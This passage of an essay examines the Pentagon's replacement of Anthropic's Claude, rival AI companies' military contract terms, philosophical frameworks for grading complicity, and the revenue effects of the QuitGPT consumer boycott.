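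The Pentagon had a substitute on paper within hours, when OpenAI announced its deal, but moving the work took about seven months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that installing a different model was simple, but staff had built a lot around the old one. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it contained prompts and automated workflows made with Anthropic's programming tool, the Air Force Times (2026) reported. The head of a security contractor predicted that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing the alternatives,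 Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about a month after Trump's six-month deadline but much sooner than the contractor had predicted.

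The Pentagon has not published how the change affected its work. In March the Air Force Times found that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and that others were delaying the switch because they thought Claude was better. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would go on checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. By autumn, Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said there had been no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael negotiated the break and Sankar's company sells Maven, so neither is neutral. But models improve so quickly that the substitutes available in September may well have been better than Claude was in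 February.

In the invented example, most of the effect of refusing came from three months in which the army had no AI system. The Pentagon had no such gap, because it kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, including during the weeks when American forces were hitting thousands of targets in Iran. Anthropic didn't want a gap either. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The refusal therefore probably had almost no effect on the number of strikes, though it may have changed the terms on which the military gets its AI.

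### The substitutes' terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the company's contract. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", which is essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. The models may not direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so the limit is only as strict as those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. The company supplies the models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety systems, and not on devices that a weapon could carry.

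Transformer, in *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, called OpenAI's original claim to have ruled out mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March, after a backlash from staff and the public, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data the government buys. The ban is close to what Anthropic had wanted, and Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to it by making surveillance a public issue a few days earlier. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

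Google accepted weaker terms two months later. Its contract gives it no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful decisions, the Washington Examiner reported in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must also adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google says it remains committed to keeping AI out of mass domestic surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lack human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the contract's wording on this doesn't bind the Pentagon. xAI also accepted "all lawful use".

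So the refusal seems to have improved one rival's terms but not the others'. The government's response may have made other companies more willing to sign. Before the break, an official said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Google can now argue that refusing would be a serious legal and business risk, and can point out that OpenAI and xAI signed first. This looks like one of Glover's spirals, with each signature making the next easier to defend. But OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military work before the break, so they might have accepted similar terms anyway.

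Anthropic's refusal also made later refusals less powerful, and probably no single supplier will have as much leverage again. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and it now uses several. Small suppliers also gained. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports that the start-up EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, which came through within weeks of the dispute. Its chief executive suspects a connection but can't prove one. Sankar's list of replacements includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their makers can't easily withdraw them.

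### Staying to prevent worse

George's case also suggests a bolder argument, that conscientious people should take or keep such jobs so that the work doesn't go to someone worse. Some evidence for this comes from Google. In 2018 staff protests led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the military's programme for analysing drone footage with AI. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI also tightened its surveillance clause after pressure from its staff.

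Google's classified deal is evidence that employee pressure can fail. About 1,000 people eventually signed the letter opposing it, and Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote of spending two months trying to prevent it. Google signed anyway. A former employee told Nolan that the company had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder to organise. Layoffs have also weakened employees. A DeepMind researcher said many staff didn't know about the deal. Employee pressure may work better against a single project such as the drone challenge than against a contract to supply the general-purpose model.

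Another problem with the argument for staying is that a company that can easily replace an employee can usually ignore that employee's objections too. If the employee is hard to replace, refusing to do the work would have a large effect. Staying to prevent worse therefore makes most sense for people whose refusal would achieve little but who can still change the work, such as an engineer whose managers listen to her but whose job an equally skilled colleague could take over. Some people are surely in this position, but a good salary gives employees a motive to believe they are in it even when they aren't.

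Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job to do it as slowly as possible without being fired. Glover doubts that many people could keep this up, because years of deceiving colleagues are hard to confine to one part of life. Campaigning against the work while doing it would also look hypocritical. An engineer who openly argues for a civilian warning doesn't have to deceive anyone, but can still look hypocritical to people outside the company.

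### What replaceability excuses

When the aim of refusing is to prevent harm, being replaceable weakens the reason to refuse, especially if the substitute would do much the same work. If an engineer's replacement could start the same day and do identical work, refusing would prevent no harm unless it had side effects. If the replacement would do much more harm, that is a reason to take the job.

The argument doesn't change who is responsible for work once someone has done it. A hired killer can't plead that another killer was available, and Gardner's crowbar lender can't plead that the burglar had other ways in. If the military used Claude in an unlawful strike before October, the fact that Grok could have done the job doesn't clear Anthropic. If it uses Grok in an unlawful strike now, xAI may be complicit and Anthropic is not, even though Anthropic's refusal helped create the need for a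 replacement.

Complicity is only pro tanto wrong, though, so George may have a good enough reason to contribute to chemical weapons if taking the job would slow the research. But the rival would have to be much worse than George, not just slightly keener, and George would need evidence of that rather than the word of the man offering him the job.

The excuse is weakest when several suppliers use it about each other. Each of the eight companies with classified agreements can say that the other seven would fill its place. That may be true of each one, but together they give the military its choice of suppliers. George could do nothing about his rival's decision, but an AI company often has some influence over its rivals and the terms they get. OpenAI evidently believed this when it asked the department to offer everyone the same terms.

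## Degrees of complicity

A targeting engineer and a chatbot subscriber may both be complicit in the same unlawful bombing, but hardly anyone would blame them equally. Lepora and Goodin make the blame for an act of complicity depend on four things:

- how bad the principal wrongdoer's act is
- how responsible the contributor is for the contributing act
- how large the contribution is
- how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose

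Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes this out as a formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies both halves of the sum, so someone who bears none is not to blame at all. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but not voluntarily, and so bears no blame. Shared purpose only adds to the total, so a contributor who would rather the wrong didn't happen can still be to blame for contributing.

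### The four factors

Badness refers to how bad the wrong is, which is different from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin discuss a man who makes another man shoot a woman by threatening to kill the shooter's wife. The shooting is worse than the threat, but the man who made the threat is more to blame, because he acted freely. So a contributor can be more to blame than the principal wrongdoer. A company director who knows that an army's target lists are unreliable might be more to blame for a strike than a young officer whose superiors vouched for the lists.

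A person bears responsibility only if they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, about the wrong and their own part in it. If any of these conditions is missing, they aren't complicit at all. "Should have known" covers only what the person could have found out, so someone without a security clearance isn't expected to know what was in a report that only cleared staff could read.

Contribution is the most complicated factor. Lepora and Goodin break it down further, and these are the parts that matter most for AI:

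- Centrality is the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by how likely each is, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose an army that means to bomb homes has a 50% chance of using company A's tool, a 30% chance of using company B's and a 20% chance of planning by hand. A's centrality is 50%. An engineer whom A could replace in a day has a much lower one.
- Proximity depends on how many chance events and other people's choices lie between the act and the wrong. Someone who writes code that ranks targets is much nearer than someone who improved the underlying model two years earlier.
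- Reversibility is how easily anyone can undo the contribution. A five-year contract locks in far more than a monthly subscription.
- Frequency, which Goodin and Lepora list in a later article, separates the engineer who maintains the tool every week from one who once fixed a bug in it.

They also distinguish people who make a plan from people who only follow it. One scientist may help plan a nuclear bomb while another does technical work on the bomb purely for the pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. They judge all of this by what a person could expect at the time, so an engineer whose ranking feature the army switched off just before the bombing would be as complicit as if the army had used it.

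People can also share a wrongdoer's purpose to different degrees, and someone who doesn't share it at all may still have to justify their contribution. *On Complicity and Compromise*, by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, begins with a question that a young soldier in a poor, war-torn country asked Lepora, who is a doctor. He wanted to know whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Lepora and Goodin hold that such an answer can be complicit and still be the best thing to do in a bad situation.

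### Doubts about the arithmetic

Multiplying works well when a factor is zero, because a person who contributed nothing or was forced to help shouldn't get any of the blame. It is less reliable for intermediate values. Suppose an assessor gives a targeting engineer 5 out of 10 for responsibility and 4 for contribution, and a salesperson 9 and 2. The engineer scores 20 and the salesperson 18. If a colleague gives the salesperson 3 for contribution instead, the salesperson scores 27, and nobody could say whether 2 or 3 is correct. The second half of the formula leaves out how bad the wrongdoing is, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's.

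Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", and these problems are tolerable in a rule of thumb. Hugo Slim, who reviewed the book, found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their own situation.

Other philosophers have tried to measure contribution more rigorously. Michael Moore holds that causal strength usually weakens along a chain of events, and gives the example of a match that causes an explosion. If the match's dryness was 20% of the cause of its lighting, the lighting was 40% of the cause of someone dropping it, the drop was 40% of the cause of its landing in a beaker, and the landing was 50% of the cause of the explosion, then the dryness was only 1.6% of the cause of the explosion. By the same method, a subscriber several links away from a bombing would contribute almost nothing to it.

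Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, object that Moore doesn't say where such percentages come from. They propose comparing how close each cause came to being enough by itself. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. The chance of a crash was 90% given the drunkenness, whatever the weather, and 20% given the rain, whatever the state of the driver. The drunkenness then contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, and the rain 18%. They also deny that the time between a cause and its effect matters. Someone who lights a very slow fuse to a bomb under a house contributes a great deal to a death several days later, but much less if the fuse fizzles out and lightning happens to set off the bomb seconds later.

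Carolina Sartorio argues, as Frowe and Renzo report in *Introduction*, that nothing can be "more of a cause" than something else in a sense that bears on moral responsibility. Part of her argument is that causes can be ranked by how necessary they were or by how nearly sufficient they were, and the two rankings sometimes differ. Beebee and Kaiserman reply that this shows only that there is more than one kind of degree. That seems right, but they accept that there may then sometimes be no answer to who is more responsible.

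### The Catholic scale

Catholic moral theologians have graded cooperation with wrongdoers for centuries, mainly to help people who have to work alongside them. They call cooperation formal if the helper intends the wrong, and consider it always wrong. If the helper doesn't intend the wrong, the cooperation is material, and a serious enough reason can justify it. *The Principle of Cooperation* (Keenan and Kopfensteiner, 1995) mentions the traditional case of a servant who carries his master's letters to a woman with whom the master is having an affair. The servant cooperates formally if he approves of the affair, and materially if he is simply delivering the post.

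Someone who denies intending a wrong may still cooperate in it formally. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *What is the Principle of Cooperation in Evil?* describes the chief executive of a Catholic hospital who signs a profitable deal with another hospital, knowing that it includes rooms for sterilisations, which the Church forbids. The executive wants only the profit but has chosen the sterilisations as a means to it, so the cooperation is formal. A company director who approves a contract specifically to supply unlawful strikes, purely for the revenue, would be in a similar position.

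Material cooperation may be proximate or remote, depending on how directly it affects the wrong. Suppose a Catholic hospital and its neighbour, which performs sterilisations, share the cost of a system that pipes anaesthetic to both buildings. The Center counts this as proximate cooperation, and a shared laundry as remote. A general-purpose model is much like the anaesthetic system, since harmless and wrongful users share it. Cleaning an AI company's offices is more like the laundry.

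Theologians also separate immediate from mediate cooperation, but they disagree on the definitions. For the Center, cooperation is immediate if the wrong couldn't happen without it, as when one hospital supplies all the instruments for another's forbidden operations. For the American bishops, whose text Keenan and Kopfensteiner quote, cooperation is immediate if the helper's action has the same object as the wrongdoer's, meaning roughly that both are doing the same thing. A company that supplies an army's only targeting tool would be an immediate cooperator by the Center's definition but probably not by the bishops', because selling software isn't bombing. The choice of definition matters because immediate cooperation is wrong except perhaps under duress.

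Under the Center's definition, nobody's help is essential if a wrongdoer could easily get the same help elsewhere, so each of the eight companies with classified agreements could call itself a mediate cooperator. Centrality has the same weakness, because each company's score falls as rivals sign up, even though the army's access to AI improves. Lepora and Goodin reduce this problem by counting help that might have been needed, so each marksman in a firing squad contributes to the killing even if the others would have hit the victim anyway.

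The Catholic scale fits customers badly. According to Farrell, the theologian Albino Barrera thinks it can't explain how people who each add a tiny amount to a harm caused by a whole market become complicit in it. The scale is more useful for suppliers, and encourages them to keep as far from the wrong as they can while doing the rest of the work. Anthropic did something like this with its two limits on military use. In March 2026 fourteen Catholic scholars filed a brief supporting the company, which they said had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*.

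### The UN scale

Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply to companies rather than individuals, a business can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship. The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative explains that a business causes a harm when its own activities are enough to produce it. According to the campaign group BankTrack, the UN human rights office has advised that a bank contributes to a harm if, for example, its decisions influence a client in a way that makes the harm more likely.

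A business that contributes to a harm may have to help put it right, while one that is only linked to the harm doesn't, though it may choose to. This gives companies a motive to describe themselves as only linked. BankTrack recounts that John Ruggie, who wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, was "deeply troubled" by a paper that seemed to play down banks' responsibilities in this way. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) treats contribution and linkage as parts of a continuum.

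In an unlawful bombing, the army causes the harm and the company that built the targeting tool contributes to it. A firm that sells the army payroll software is at most linked to the harm. A supplier of a general-purpose model could be contributing or only linked. It contributes if it loosens the model's safety settings at the army's request, as Google has agreed to do, and this makes unlawful use more likely.

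The scale also covers investment funds. After a Swiss decision on a complaint about the bank UBS and the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision, BankTrack and OECD Watch asked the UN office for advice. The office named no bank or investment, but said that buying and holding a company's shares creates a business relationship with it, according to Manifest's *Shareholder-focused capitalism beginning to fray*. A fund can therefore be linked to a harm, and have to use its influence over the company, without being complicit. The formula has no category for such a link because it measures only blame.

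### Guns, food and general-purpose models

*Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (Fabre 2009) discusses civilians who supply an army fighting an unjust war. Some philosophers think that civilians who supply weapons can lose their immunity from attack, while those who supply food or medical care can't, because soldiers need guns as soldiers but food as human beings. Fabre rejects this distinction, since an army can't fight without food either. In Fabre's view, a civilian's liability to attack depends on whether their contribution, taken by itself, is causally significant enough.

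Fabre's examples apply the same standard to weapons and to other supplies, such as food. Tightening screws on tank engines, designing a tiny part for a gun and adjusting a food-packaging machine aren't significant enough. Taking charge of a factory's sales contracts with the army might be, and so might driving a truckload of munitions or protective clothing to an armoured division.

Beebee and Kaiserman agree that there is no neat line between supplying guns and supplying food, but they doubt that kinds of job can be sorted by contribution at all. A worker who tightens a screw makes a tiny contribution if anyone could have done it and several people check it afterwards. The contribution may be very large if the worker was the only specialist who could have done it and noticed the loose screw by luck. A truck driver whom a dozen colleagues could replace may also contribute very little. This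 is a good reason to treat any ranking of occupations, including the one below, as a ranking of typical cases.

A general-purpose model is like food in that its maker produces it for everyone and the army is one customer among many. But soldiers don't need it to live, and analysts who use it to sort targets are using it to fight. If medics used the same model to translate patients' records, it would belong in the same category as food. The best comparison is probably fuel, which heats homes and also moves tanks. A version the company has adapted for classified networks, with its engineers working at military headquarters, is closer to guns. Whichever comparison applies, Fabre would still require each person's own contribution to be significant.

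None of the eight people below is a legitimate target for attack, however much blame they bear. People who write software, sell it, pay for it or own shares in it are civilians. Lazar (2017) quotes the basic rule of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which the parties to a conflict may direct operations "only against military objectives".

Moral theory also separates whether someone is to blame from whether others may harm them. Beebee and Kaiserman imagine someone who carelessly drops a cigarette and starts a forest fire that soon goes out. Lightning later starts another fire, which threatens somebody's life. The smoker deserves blame for being careless, but nobody may use the smoker as a human shield against the second fire. They also describe Lazar's dilemma for anyone who wants to choose targets by degree of responsibility. A threshold high enough to protect most civilians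 on the unjust side would also protect most of its soldiers, while one low enough to make the soldiers legitimate targets would do the same to most of the civilians.

### Eight people

Return to the invented case in which an army uses a company's targeting tool to bomb homes without checking who is inside, newspapers report it, and the company renews the contract. Assume that the eight people below have all read the reports, that none of them wants homes bombed, and that they carry on as before. From most to least complicit, they are:

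1. The founding investor with a board seat, who voted for the renewal. That decision kept the tool in the army's hands and is hard to reverse. One vote may not have changed the result, but Beebee and Kaiserman point out that a cabinet minister whose vote sways the others contributes more to an unjust war than the rest of the cabinet, and a founding investor is often that kind of director. An investor who voted against renewal would be much further down.
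2. The engineer on the targeting tool, who is closest to the bombing and contributes to it every working day. The engineer couldn't end the contract and might lose a livelihood by refusing the work, which is why the investor comes first. But the gap is small. Because the investor has more power and the engineer is closer, there may be no correct answer about which of them is more to blame.
3. The salesperson for military contracts, who knows the customer and negotiated the deal, which is one of Fabre's examples of a contribution that might be significant. Since the army already wanted to renew, a colleague could probably have closed the sale.
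4. The engineer who trains the general model. The tool depends on this work, but so do millions of harmless uses, and many other people's choices come between a training run and a bombing. If the whole war is unjust, this engineer moves closer to the salesperson, because nearly every military use then serves the wrong.
5. The paying subscriber, whose $20 a month goes into the company's general revenue. The amount is tiny, but the subscriber could stop paying at any time and probably has a choice of other chatbots.
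6. The index-fund saver, who receives a sliver of the profit. The fund usually buys shares from earlier owners, so the company gets none of the money, and the fund casts the votes.
7. The free user, who pays nothing and costs the company computing power. The company may still train on the user's conversations or cite its number of users when it raises money.
8. The office cleaner, who may work down the corridor from the targeting team but whose work would be the same if the company sold insurance. A year's cleaning is worth far more to the company than a year's subscription, but the company pays for the cleaning and could easily hire someone else.

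The top three are far ahead of the bottom four. The order within the bottom four matters much less, and a reasonable person could reverse it.

The ranking also leaves out how many wrongs each person is responsible for. Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* distinguishes the scope of a person's blame from its degree. The targeting engineer may be almost as much to blame for this bombing as the investor, but the investor shares responsibility for every contract the board approves.

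### When knowledge or purpose changes

Secrecy can change the order completely. Suppose the army's failures were classified, and only the investor and the salesperson knew about them. A targeting engineer who couldn't have found out isn't to blame, despite being closest to the bombing. An engineer who suspected something and deliberately didn't ask would still be to blame, because culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. Extra knowledge adds much less blame for someone who contributes almost nothing. A cleaner who finds a damning strike report in a bin knows more than any subscriber but is still near the bottom of the list.

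Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose can move a person far up the ranking. The scores in this example are invented, and badness is set at 1. The engineer gets 0.8 for responsibility and 0.5 for contribution, and so scores 0.4. A typical subscriber also gets 0.8 for responsibility but only a millionth for contribution, and so scores almost zero. If the subscriber pays because they want these families dead, and gets 0.6 for shared purpose, the second half of the formula adds 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the subscriber ranks above the engineer. If the investor gets 0.9 for responsibility and 0.6 for contribution, they score 0.54 and stay just ahead of the subscriber.

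| Person | All know, none wants the bombing | Only the investor and salesperson know | All know, and the subscriber wants the bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding investor | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Targeting engineer | 2nd | Not to blame | 3rd |
| Salesperson | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| General-model engineer | 4th | Not to blame | 5th |
| Paying subscriber | 5th | Not to blame | 2nd |
| Index-fund saver | 6th | Not to blame | 6th |
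| Free user | 7th | Not to blame | 7th |
| Office cleaner | 8th | Not to blame | 8th |

Second place seems too high for a subscriber who contributes only $20 a month. This subscriber may well be a worse person than the engineer, but has done far less harm to the families. Multiplying purpose by contribution would fix that, but would also make the hateful subscriber almost as blameless as one who only wants help with emails. The Catholic scale handles the case better. The subscriber's cooperation is formal, so no good reason could justify paying even $20 for that purpose, but this doesn't imply that the subscriber is more to blame than the engineer.

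Wanting one's own country to win a just war doesn't count as sharing a wrongful purpose, since someone can want victory and be appalled by careless bombing. Good purposes don't reduce the score, so an engineer who stays on the targeting team to add a warning about civilians lowers it only so far as the warning makes the wrong smaller. Lepora and Goodin would consider separately whether the good that such a person does justifies being complicit. Slim's example is Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust.

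## Customers

A subscriber who paid $20 a month ranks low among the people who contributed to the unlawful bombing. But customers give an AI company more than fees, and the biggest pay it millions of dollars, so not all customers rank equally low.

### What a customer gives

An AI company spends part of each customer's fee on running the chatbot for that customer, and only the rest can pay for anything an army might use. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September and spent about $17.5 billion, so customers' fees are not producing a surplus that the company can spend on its military business. A customer who uses the chatbot all day on a flat fee may cost the company more than they pay.

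Customers also supply data. If the terms and the user's settings allow it, the company can train on their conversations and learn from what they ask for, even if they never offer an opinion. Some customers also rate answers or report mistakes. If this data teaches a model to read tables properly, an intelligence analyst benefits as much as an accountant. But the company has so many users that one person's ratings hardly matter, and most of what it learns from people's emails and recipes has little to do with war.

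The fourth contribution is public standing. TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. A large user base helps a company raise money, recruit staff and win business customers. Free users add to the total as much as subscribers do, and can damage the company's standing as easily by leaving a one-star review.

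### Which way the subsidy runs

Each of the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic earns that much in about 26 hours at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's revenue was running at $40 billion a year by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, so the full $200 million would be 0.5% of a year's revenue.

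Actual military revenue is harder to find. In March, Anthropic told a court that it expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026). Based on Nolan's growth figures, the company's revenue that quarter was about $4.8 billion, so the military's share was less than 1%.

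Any subsidy runs from civilian customers to the military. The clearest case is Anthropic's offer to keep supplying the military "at nominal cost" while it moved to other companies. An ordinary contract may well cover the cost of running the model. The military is then subsidized only in the sense that other people paid to develop the model, which is equally true of a small accountancy firm that uses Claude.

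These proportions weaken a few common arguments. Military work brings in too little to keep chatbots cheap. A company that lost civilian customers probably couldn't replace the revenue with military contracts either. If OpenAI lost 2% of its revenue, it would need to replace $800 million a year, four times the ceiling. Nor can a company plausibly say that it needs the money from its present contract, although it may be thinking of later ones. Anthropic, for example, expected its public sector business to reach several billion dollars within five years.

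### Free users, subscribers and business buyers

Free users now bring in some money through advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February. By August the ads were earning nearly $1 billion a year. Across 1.2 billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar each per year, compared with $240 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month.

A large business brings an AI company far more revenue than a subscriber does. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The large customers paid an average of $2.2 million and the smaller ones about $230, so one large customer brought in as much revenue as more than 9,000 small ones. The five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in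 the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI depends less on businesses, but this summer they overtook consumers as its larger source of revenue.

A subscriber can only accept an AI company's terms or leave, but a bank that spends $10 million a year can ask for notice before the company loosens its limits on military use, or for the right to end the contract early if it does. The bank also has the resources to find out what the company sells to armies, so it has less excuse for not knowing. On Lepora and Goodin's four factors, the bank is more to blame than a subscriber if it carries on as before, though its contribution is still remote from any bombing.

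In March, some large customers put pressure on Anthropic in the opposite direction from the boycott. Its chief commercial officer told the court that a financial technology firm had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. The officer also said that a $15 million contract was on hold and that more than 100 business customers had asked how being associated with the company might affect them. Anthropic had a reason to make the damage sound serious, since it was asking the court for relief. If the account is accurate, the financial technology firm withdrew as much money as about 21,000 subscribers would have by cancelling, and it did so because Anthropic had refused the military's terms.

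### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, was not originally about war. Its organisers say they started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donated $25 million to a pro-Trump fund, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). They also objected to the company's work for the immigration agency ICE. Another campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, recommended QuitGPT on those two grounds without mentioning the military.

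Then OpenAI announced its classified deal. The best-known figures on what followed come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than on the day before. Downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday.

The usual figure for comparison is Lee's 9%, which is the average change in ChatGPT uninstalls from one day to the next. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) wrongly calls it the app's average daily churn. If 9% of users left every day, ChatGPT would lose 94% of its users in a month. A better guide is the number of daily uninstalls, which from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times its level in the previous 30 days.

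Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of people who deleted ChatGPT, so a threefold increase could still be small. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably due to the weekend, because the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Downloads also fell on the Saturday, but they had risen by 14% on the Friday, so Saturday's total was only about 1% below Thursday's. People who deleted the app in anger may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser, or kept paying for it, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

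The effect on Claude is much easier to see. Its American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. It reached the top of Apple's American app chart and overtook ChatGPT in daily downloads for the first time. But Claude was already growing. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that Super Bowl advertisements in February had raised its daily users by 11%. Similarweb, another analytics firm, warned that the dispute might not explain the whole increase, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026).

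A new Claude user hasn't necessarily stopped using ChatGPT. In a survey of 170 people described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), respondents used an average of 2.8 chatbots, and 17.6% used just one.

### How many people took part, and for how long

In early March, QuitGPT said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure it later raised to 2.5 million. Farrant explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the 1.5 million covered people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the website. The 700,000 that Everything-PR reported in June is lower because it covers only people who had pledged to cancel. Outsiders can't check how many did cancel, because OpenAI doesn't publish cancellations.

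The boycott could have cost OpenAI at most $360 million a year if 1.5 million people took part, or $600 million if 2.5 million did, assuming that everyone counted had been paying $20 a month and cancelled for good. Either sum is more than the $200 million ceiling of its 2025 contract, so a boycott on that scale could in principle have made the military work unprofitable. But even $600 million is only 1.5% of the revenue OpenAI was earning by August, and the true loss was surely much smaller, since many of those counted had only shared a post or had never paid.

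ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high after news coverage faded. They peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times the average, according to Huang's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Claude led in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March. In March, ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier, and in April they were 132% higher, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Uninstall Rate Up 132% Year Over Year as Competition Bites* (2026). The April increase may mostly reflect growth in users, since ChatGPT's weekly users had more than doubled in the year to February.

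Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven leading apps at 38.7% in March, down from almost 52% six months before. But March was the fourth monthly fall in a row, so the decline began before the Pentagon deal. ChatGPT's weekly users kept rising, from 900 million in late February to 1.2 billion in September.

Claude kept more of its gains. Apptopia found that Claude's share of daily users rose from about 4% to 10% in March. Its share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites tripled between January and March, to 2.91%, then fell only slightly, to 2.66%, in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). The boycott therefore seems to have helped the company that refused much more than it hurt the company that signed.

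### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added its ban on deliberately monitoring Americans. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman admitted the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. The timing and Altman's apology suggest that the public reaction mattered.

Customers weren't the only people complaining, though. Objections from OpenAI's staff, or the attention that Anthropic's refusal had drawn to surveillance, might have been enough to prompt the change. It also came a week before uninstalls peaked, so OpenAI was responding to a weekend of anger and perhaps to fear of what would follow.

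QuitGPT's main complaint was that the Pentagon could use the technology for "any lawful purpose", and OpenAI kept almost the same phrase in its contract. OpenAI also continued to supply the Pentagon, and in August ChatGPT was added to the department's in-house platform. The boycott probably helped win a better surveillance clause, which the Pentagon was willing to accept within days. There is no sign that it changed OpenAI's decision to supply the military.

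### Moving to a rival

QuitGPT recommended several replacements for ChatGPT, including Claude and Gemini, and warned people against Grok. The advice to choose Claude was odd for someone worried about unlawful air strikes. The war on Iran began the day uninstalls jumped, and the language model reportedly used in Maven was Claude, not ChatGPT. Anthropic also stressed that it had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". The advice to choose Gemini looked poor too after Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI's in April.

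The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, so a new Claude subscriber is now less closely connected to American air strikes than a new ChatGPT subscriber. That could change again if the courts or a new contract bring Anthropic back.

Whether switching makes sense depends on what the customer objects to. A pacifist gains almost nothing by moving between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since all three have willingly supplied armed forces. QuitGPT also listed smaller services such as Lumo and Confer, which would suit a pacifist better, although a small service may run on a model that a larger company trained. Someone who objects only to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons had a good reason to prefer Anthropic in February, when it was losing government business over those two uses. That reason weakened when OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause.

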